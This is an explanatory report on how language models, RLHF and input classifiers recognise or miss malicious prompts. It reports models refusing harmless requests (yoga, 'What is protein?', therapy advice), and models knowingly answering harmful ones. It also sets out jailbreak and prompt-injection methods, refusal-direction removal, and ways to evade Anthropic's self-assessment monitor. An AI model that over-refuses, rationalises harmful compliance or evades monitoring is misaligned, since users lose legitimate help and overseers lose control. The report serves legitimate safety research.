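# Adversarial training, input classifiers and RLHF: do they help language models recognise malicious prompts?

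## What does it mean for a language model to recognise a malicious prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most of their users ask for ordinary things, but a few want help with a crime, a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers try to stop their models from helping by training them to decline and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the model's input and output. Both measures can reduce the number of harmful answers, but that alone does not show that any part of the system has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a system can decline for poor reasons or comply even when it has good reasons to decline.

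### How developers make a chat model

Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) more accurately. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example conversations that contain the sort of answers an assistant should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When the scores come from a second model trained on people's choices between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

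Language models learn to refuse mostly after pretraining, from example refusals and from scores that favour them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of needless refusals, cites OpenAI's observation that an early version of GPT-4 gave helpful answers even to unsafe prompts, and that it had to train later versions to refuse. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of crimes and poisons, and warnings about both, so a model could learn a good deal about what is harmful before it learns to refuse anything.

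### Malicious prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's message, the conversation so far, the developer's standing instructions and any attached documents. A malicious prompt is an input meant to make a model give harmful help or act against the interests of its developer or user. The simplest kind is an open request for something harmful.

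A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model's safeguards fail to stop it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and submits the result, *P′* = *T*(*P*). The model returns an answer *R* = *M*(*P′*). The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that *R* fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares *R* with the original request because the disguise may have changed the wording too much for *P′* to be a useful reference. *T* can be a role-play framing, a change of language, a gradual approach over several turns, or a string of characters found by automated search. The model usually has to work out what the attacker wants in order to give a useful answer, so it has much of the information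 that would mark the request as harmful. A successful jailbreak therefore does not by itself prove that the model failed to recognise the request as malicious.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in a web page, email, shared document or other material that the model reads on behalf of an innocent user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, which go against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against the intent of the user, for instance by sending out private data or deleting files. A model cannot always recognise an injection from its wording alone, because an instruction to forward a file to a certain address is routine if the user wrote it but an attack if a stranger planted it in an email.

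Skill at detecting one kind of malicious prompt carries over poorly to the others, so a single detection rate for all of them can hide large gaps. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard classifier caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect prompt injections. A general-purpose Llama model, asked to act as the judge, caught 85.8%, 60.0% and 7.1%, respectively.

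### Recognition, refusal and blocking

A system can catch a harmful prompt inside the model, in the model's answer, or in a classifier outside it.

Evidence that a language model recognises a malicious prompt can be found in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes patterns in the activations that reflect something like "this seems harmful" and appear before the model has formulated a response. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, can detect such a pattern. The pattern affects the user only if the model or another component acts on it. In the model's answer, the sign of recognition is a refusal. A separate classifier outside the model assesses the prompt, the answer or both, and can block the exchange regardless of what the main model would have written.

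In this report, a model or classifier recognises a malicious prompt if it represents the prompt as harmful, whatever happens next. We use "refuse" when the model declines in its answer and "block" when a classifier stops the prompt.

Users see only that no answer came, and many benchmarks record only that. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 test prompts to each of six models and used the technical data returned with each reply to find out what had stopped the unanswered prompts. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's input classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model itself wrote refusals to 790. About half of what such a benchmark would have reported as the model's refusals were therefore classifier blocks, and 517 of those blocks fell on prompts that the test sets label benign. Two of the other models had no input-classifier blocks,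 so their refusal rates are not comparable with Opus 5's total, which includes them.

A block is also weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because classifiers block harmless prompts too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, to miss fewer dangerous ones, and that users experience this as the model refusing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5's filters switched a user to a less capable model for asking "What is protein?"

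Refusals can be a poor measure of whether a model recognises harm. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. Röttger and colleagues pair this prompt with an unsafe one that differs by a word or two and asks about killing a person. A model whose refusals depend mainly on the word "kill" would refuse the programmer's question even though there is no harm in it to recognise. A second model might receive the unsafe question inside a short story and answer it, because the fictional setting weakens its tendency to refuse, even though its activations mark the request as harmful. Someone who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the first model is better at recognising harm.

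Language models have refused safe prompts and accepted harmful ones despite signs that they could tell the difference. Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, about violence in safe settings such as video games. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of 25 questions and partly refused the other, although most of its answers showed that it had registered the safe setting. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found harmful prompts that models accepted even though the models' internal states grouped those prompts with other harmful ones.

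Because refusals are a poor guide to recognition, researchers use other signals. They train probes on activations, or ask the model whether a prompt could cause harm. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, they can read that too. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) looks for sentences in which a model clearly understands that a request is harmful and then rationalises fulfilling it. Any of these signals can mislead. For example, a probe that has only learned to respond to alarming words will appear to detect harm if every harmful prompt in the test contains such words. Matched pairs like the two "kill" questions are a good way to expose this.

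### How researchers measure a defence

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests tried, that yield a harmful answer. These two rates can differ widely. If each attempt at a jailbreak independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries the same request a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. The rate also depends on what counts as harmful. In tests of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answer on a scoring sheet. Xu and colleagues write that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, and that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated.

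Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing or blocking a legitimate request. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so the attack success rate should be read alongside the over-refusal rate. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and the 2023 version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The six models that Jordan tested in August 2026 wrote refusals to only 0.4% to 2.8% of the same prompts, but they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless prompts.

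Jailbreaks also differ in scope. Some unlock a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one strategy that works for most harmful requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that universal jailbreaks worry developers more because a dangerous technical project involves many steps. A novice would need reliable and detailed help with nearly all of them, and would often be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. A defence that lets through scattered answers may therefore still prevent most of the harm if no single method works across the whole domain.

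The last distinction is where the test attacks come from. An unseen attack is of a kind that was absent from the defence's training data, so it tests whether the defence generalises. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence being tested. Many evaluations use neither and rely on a fixed collection of published jailbreaks. Those prompts worked against some earlier model, but developers have since been able to study them, and a defence can block every one while remaining vulnerable to close variants. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that fixed prompts never change in response to the defence, whereas an attacker can find its weaknesses by reading each reply and revising the next attempt.

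Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections by making the user's real instructions more prominent. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. The same is true to a lesser extent of adaptive tests, since a better attacker may come along.

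### Why rare attacks make false alarms matter

A classifier's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a Llama judge with four differently worded instructions. With one wording, the judge caught 11% of indirect prompt injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it caught 93% of the injections but flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

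Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm a system when attacks are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10 million prompts are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them.

| | False-alarm rate of 0.05% | False-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 16% | about 0.9% |

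The classifier in the right-hand column correctly labels 99% of harmless prompts and 95% of malicious ones, but more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use, gives the precision, meaning the share of flags that are right:

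precision = (*π* × *d*) / (*π* × *d* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

Here *π* is the share of prompts that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. In the example *π* is 0.0001, so harmless prompts outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected for this reason. Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. On a test set that is half malicious, the classifier with the 1% false-alarm rate would be right on 99% of its flags. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of the agents' actions, and found that attacks or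 anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Their own detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless record 88% of the time, but when attacks were 2% of the total, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens to the prompt next. Sending it to a second, more thorough classifier uses some computation, whereas refusing it denies a legitimate user an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers they measured on real traffic raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 extra refusals per 10 million prompts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the successor system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 prompts per 10 million.

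## Do models recognise harmful prompts that they still answer?

At least in open-weight chat models, the activations often mark a prompt as harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. Part of this distinction between harmful and harmless prompts seems to exist before safety training starts. However, some jailbreaks also hide the harm while the model is reading the prompt. Evidence about the strongest commercial models is less direct because outsiders cannot inspect their activations.

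### How researchers read a model's activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways tend to lie close together, so if harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups, something in the model's processing distinguishes them.

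The simplest way to describe the gap between two groups is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those of the harmful examples. A linear probe works similarly, but it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number. Researchers usually take the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

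A direction that separates the two groups may not affect the model's answers. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding *v* to the activations while the model is running and checking whether the answers change.

### What models learn before safety training

A base model has only been through pretraining, and alignment is the later training that makes it helpful and teaches it to refuse. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, compared base and aligned versions of models from five families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They took malicious questions from three published benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write normal ones. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers to use the activations at the last token to distinguish malicious questions from normal ones. Before the first layer,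 the classifiers did little better than guessing. A few layers later, they were right more than 95% of the time, and they did about as well on base models as on aligned ones.

To find out what alignment adds, Zhou and colleagues translated activations from the middle layers into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. In aligned models, malicious prompts led to words with a negative tone and normal prompts to positive ones, and later layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. Base models showed no such link. When the researchers disrupted the link, the share of malicious requests that Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, answered rose from 11% to 79%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose only from 0% to 1.7%. The researchers conclude that models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts during pretraining, and that alignment connects this distinction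 to refusal.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two language models wrote the normal questions and the malicious ones came from elsewhere, so the classifiers may have picked up differences in style or topic. The poor result before the first layer does not rule this out. At that point, the last token's activations carry information only about that token, which in a chat format is the same closing marker for every prompt. Matched pairs like the two "kill" questions would have been a harder test.

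The study's jailbreak result has a similar problem. The simple classifiers could also sort activations into jailbreaks, plain malicious questions and normal questions. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers still represent jailbreaks as harmful. But many jailbreaks contain strings of nonsense characters or elaborate fictional framings, and a classifier could separate them by these odd features without the model representing them as harmful. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier trained only on plain malicious questions and normal questions labelled the jailbreaks as malicious.

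Models plausibly acquire much of their ability to recognise harmful prompts before alignment, but this experiment shows only that base models contain information that helps separate the two sets of prompts. It is less certain how much of that information concerns harm.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

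The yoga answer has two possible explanations. Steering may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then produce a reason to match. The researchers found the direction by taking the difference between the averages for harmful prompts, which the models normally refused, and harmless prompts, which the models normally answered. That difference could reflect harm, refusal or both, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

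Later work disputes that there is only one such direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks that the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, although those for safety and content rules were similar. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which the study attributes to a shared core. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal, but these results do not contradict the finding that a small part of the activations can switch it on or off.

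### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate recognising harm from refusing by studying harmful prompts that a chat model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed markers that follow it and signal that the model should reply. They used refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts to define two groups, then checked which group the model's mistakes fell into. The test used plain instructions, without jailbreaks.

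| The model's mistake | Closest group at the end of the instruction | Closest group at the end of the closing markers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a harmful prompt | Refused harmful prompts | Accepted harmless prompts |
| Refusing a harmless prompt | Accepted harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped prompts by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, they grouped them by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The second row of the table suggests that models sometimes refuse harmless prompts even though they have correctly represented them as harmless.

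Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Steering models along either direction made them refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone what each direction represented.

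The researchers therefore asked a different question. They told the model what a user wanted and had it answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. When the user wants to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the harmfulness direction alters the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mostly produces refusal wording.

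The refusal half of this test is less informative than it seems. When a reader of their online summary asked what counted as refusal, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction tends to elicit words with a refusing sense, which vary with the context. "No" is such a word, so a push in that direction would produce "No" about the cake whether or not the model's judgement had changed. In the researchers' own example, the same push also produces "No" about a bomb. The harmfulness result is stronger because there the model moved away from "No".

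Steering also partly addresses a general objection to probes, which is that they can find information the model never uses. For example, a probe might detect from the activations that a prompt contains spelling mistakes, even if the mistakes have no effect on the answer. Steering along the harmfulness direction does change what the model writes. However, steering may alter the activations more than any ordinary prompt would, so it does not show how much the harmfulness signal usually affects the answer.

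The same study found that the refusal signal was lower overall on jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. The researchers turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It correctly classified 75% of prompts that had used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta, correctly classified 17.8%. So most of these prompts could be identified as harmful from Qwen2's activations, even though Qwen2 answered them and Llama Guard 3 missed them.

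Training can also change how often a model refuses without much changing its recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. Because the experiment removed refusals rather than adding them, it does not prove that ordinary safety training changes recognition as little. Still, the result makes a rise in refusals poor evidence of better recognition. Zhao and colleagues examined only chat models, so their work cannot directly show what a base model recognises.

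### Jailbreaks that hide the harm as well

The most detailed follow-up comes from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*. They found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but their results on jailbreaks are less encouraging than those of Zhao and colleagues. They examined successful attacks of three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B:

- Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal.
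- Prompts that a second model had reworded suppressed the harmfulness signal but, oddly, activated the refusal signal.
- Prompts that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both, and looked much like harmless prompts internally.

Only the persona prompts fit the simple explanation that a model recognises the harm and answers anyway. The reworded prompts are hard to explain if the refusal direction alone decides whether the model answers, since the model answered them while that direction was active.

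Chua and colleagues also measured the activations during the first 32 tokens of the answer. Both signals were strong again for the persona and reworded prompts. They were weaker for the code prompts, but still distinguishable from the signals in harmless answers. The model had more information at this stage because its input now included harmful text it had written. The researchers argue that the refusal signal came too late to change an answer the model had already started.

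They then trained models to activate both signals together on harmful material, in the prompt and in the answer. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without raising over-refusal above that of the original models. The improvement fits the idea that a weak connection between recognition and refusal was part of the problem, but the training also included explicit examples of refusals, which may have contributed to the improvement.

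If the harm becomes clearer once the model starts answering, a system that checks the conversation afterwards should catch some requests that the model failed to refuse.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, which Anthropic built and has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment. The check needs little extra computation because the model's computations on the conversation are still in memory. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*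 (2026), it adds less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those the classifier had ranked as high-priority. A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions on what to look for. It also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with another AI system rather than how often self-assessment was correct.

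Self-assessment's true detection rate could differ a lot from the rate measured against the stronger classifier. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 800 of them. Self-assessment would then catch 624 of those 800 (78%), but it might catch all of the remaining 200 or none, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Some of its "false positives" might also be misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

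Training could lead the two systems to make the same mistakes. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to assess itself from examples by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded it partly for assigning priorities close to that model's. Claude may therefore repeat that model's mistakes. If the stronger classifier makes them too, the agreement score will not reveal them.

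Real cases provide evidence that does not depend on the yardstick. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 describes two cases. In one, a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the other, a group was using Claude to automate investment scams. These cases show that self-assessment finds real misuse, but not what share of all misuse it finds.

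Other tests suggest that Claude draws on general knowledge and not just a learned list of forbidden topics. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and 凤凰网 reports that detection of the missing category hardly fell, with fraud staying at 80% to more than 90%. In a comparison of four model sizes, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that more powerful models should be better at spotting misuse. It also reports that leading models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that they can answer requests they would themselves classify as harmful. A model that can recognise harmful topics missing from its training data may also fail to recognise them in an unfamiliar disguise, such as fraud hidden in a puzzle.

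### Can a prompt mislead both the answer and the assessment?

The main objection to self-assessment is that it is not independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that the model reviewing the conversation is the same one the attacker has just persuaded to cooperate. Even with access to the whole manipulative prompt, it may still follow the attacker's framing. A small separate classifier uses less of the context, but it has not been playing the role the attacker chose.

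The work on activations suggests that this need not always happen. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal often returned while the model was answering, and Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks never removed it. Assessing the answer afterwards gives the signal another opportunity to affect the outcome. This may work less well for disguised code, where the signal recovered only partly. All of these results come from open models much less capable than Claude Fable 5, so they show how self-assessment might succeed or fail, but not how often it does.

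The most relevant figures for Claude come from Anthropic's test of self-assessment as a way to block attacks as they happened. 凤凰网 reports that the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so self-assessment stopped roughly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An attacker who sees a block learns which wording triggered it and can try another. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the successful prompts misled the model both when it answered and when it assessed the conversation, and how many were reworded to evade the assessment.

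Anthropic instead runs the check in the background, where attackers get no such feedback, and groups the flags by organisation each night. An account that produces several serious flags in a day goes to the safety team, so individual errors matter less. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a detector with a 78% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would be right about only 7% of the conversations it flagged, but repeated flags on the same account are much stronger evidence. The drawback is that the user has already received the answer.

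Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of defence, and O’Shei also recommends pairing it with controls that the model cannot bypass. Anthropic's other layers are not entirely independent either. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes Anthropic's classifiers as Claude models with special instructions or fine-tuning, several of which can run at once alongside human review. A jailbreak that gives the chat model a new role does not automatically give that role to a separate classifier, but models with a common origin may still miss the same disguised request.

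## How does RLHF work, and how much does it help against malicious prompts?

RLHF trains a model to refuse by scoring refusals of harmful requests above harmful answers. A reward model assigns the scores, so RLHF depends on that model recognising the harm. With suitable data, RLHF produces assistants that give far fewer harmful answers than assistants trained only to be helpful. It is less clear whether RLHF beats simpler training methods against jailbreaks, because controlled comparisons have produced conflicting results.

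### Collecting preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and saw two answers at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful one. The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

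Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as harmful or helpful. When the researchers labelled a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. A reward model trained on such data learns an average of many people's rough judgements.

### Training the reward model

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward *r*. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability:

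P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*)))

If both answers have the same reward, the predicted probability is 50%. If *A*'s reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −ln P(people prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one)

When the two answers' rewards differ by 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the person preferred the answer with the higher reward and 2.13 if they preferred the other. Training therefore raises the rewards of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and it makes the largest corrections when the rejected answer had a much higher reward. In the red-teaming data, the preferred answer is the one the worker did not pick.

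These comparisons largely determine what a reward model can recognise. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. This makes sense because the more helpful reply to a harmful request is often the more dangerous one. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. They also gave lower rewards to answers that people had labelled harmful in a separate collection of conversations, so some of what they had learned carried over to new conversations.

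### Optimising the reward

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is only an approximation of people's preferences, and a chat model that changes too much may find strange answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

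Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, *π* the model in training and *π*₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)) over the answers that *π* generates. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the models diverge. *β* sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

If training could find the best possible model for this objective, the result would be:

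*π*\*(*y*|*x*) = *π*₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(*r*/*β*), then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the results add up to 1. Solving it for *r* and substituting into the objective shows why this is the best model. For a single prompt, the objective becomes *β* ln *Z*(*x*) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the second is zero when *π* equals *π*\* and negative otherwise, so *π*\* maximises the objective.

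### A worked example

Suppose that a model has just two possible answers to a harmful request, refusing and complying, and starts by refusing 40% of the time. The odds of refusal are then 40 to 60, or 0.67. Under the ideal formula, RLHF multiplies these odds by exp(gap/*β*), where the gap is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying. With *β* = 0.5:

| Version of the request | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate after RLHF |
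|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 54.6 | 97% |
| Disguised | 0.1 | 1.22 | 45% |
| Disguised so well that complying scores higher | −1 | 0.14 | 8% |

The three rows use the same request and chat model and differ only in the reward model's scores. If the reward model barely detects the harm, training hardly increases refusal, and if it misclassifies the request as legitimate, training makes the chat model more compliant. The reward model does have an advantage over a prompt-only filter because it also scores the answer, which may be obviously dangerous even when the request is not.

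The example shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Bai and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.001 and suspected they could have left the penalty out. At that weight, the formula would turn even a gap of 0.1 into near-certain refusal, but real training stops long before reaching the ideal result. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on plain requests can therefore change how the model handles disguised ones, though not reliably.

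### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes a popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on examples that each contain a question, a chosen answer and a discarded answer.

DPO relies on the same ideal formula, rearranged so that the reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, *Z*(*x*) cancels out:

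reward gap = *β* × [ln(*π*(chosen)/*π*₀(chosen)) − ln(*π*(discarded)/*π*₀(discarded))]

Developers can put this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and use the resulting loss to train the chat model itself. In theory this leads to the same ideal model as RLHF, but DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model writes during training. DPO also relies on the person or system that chose the better answer in each pair to recognise the harm.

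### Early results from human attackers

Bai and colleagues found that people could get harmful answers much more easily from models trained with RLHF only to be helpful than from models trained to be both helpful and harmless. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, also describes the models trained for both as significantly more harmless. Both kinds had been through RLHF, so the protection came from which preferences they were trained on. Consistent with this, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) compared models before and after preference training on general-purpose data and found conflicts between what people generally preferred and specific standards of trustworthiness.

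Harmlessness training also had the side effect that some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a simple refusal probably scores very well on hostile prompts, and that a model only has to learn to classify requests as harmful to produce one. The therapy advice suggests that some models had learned to do this crudely, treating anything sensitive as a reason for caution. Because workers had picked the worst answers, the data also contained little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request.

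Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared RLHF with other safeguards. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain models saw one example conversation, so that they would behave like a chat assistant.
- The prompted models saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
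- The rejection-sampling models wrote 16 answers, and a reward model selected the two least harmful.
- The RLHF models had been trained to maximise the scores of the same kind of reward model.

Workers did not know which model they were attacking. They usually talked to it for one to four turns, chose the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and rated their success from 0 to 4 at the end. The researchers also scored the answers with the reward model and recorded the worst score in each conversation.

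The 14 examples made no discernible difference to the workers' ratings. By those ratings, rejection-sampling models were especially hard to attack, and larger models were not clearly easier or harder to attack than smaller ones. RLHF models became more robust with size only on the reward model's scores, where they matched the rejection-sampling models at 52 billion parameters. Those scores are weak evidence because RLHF had trained the models to maximise them, so larger models may just have become better at getting high scores.

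The rejection-sampling result is more informative because rejection sampling leaves the chat model unchanged and only discards answers that the reward model scores badly. The method's success shows that the reward model could provide a lot of protection without the chat model learning to recognise anything. Ganguli and colleagues add that these models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, so some of the protection probably came from giving less useful answers.

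The study has other limits. When reviewers judged a sample of the attacks again, their agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what would be expected by chance. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, although adjusting for this did not change the main results. The researchers were unsure whether workers had the expertise to judge technical answers, and they saw no attacks that involved writing code. In informal tests, they found that the RLHF model gave harmful answers when asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset they released.

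### A comparison of seven open models

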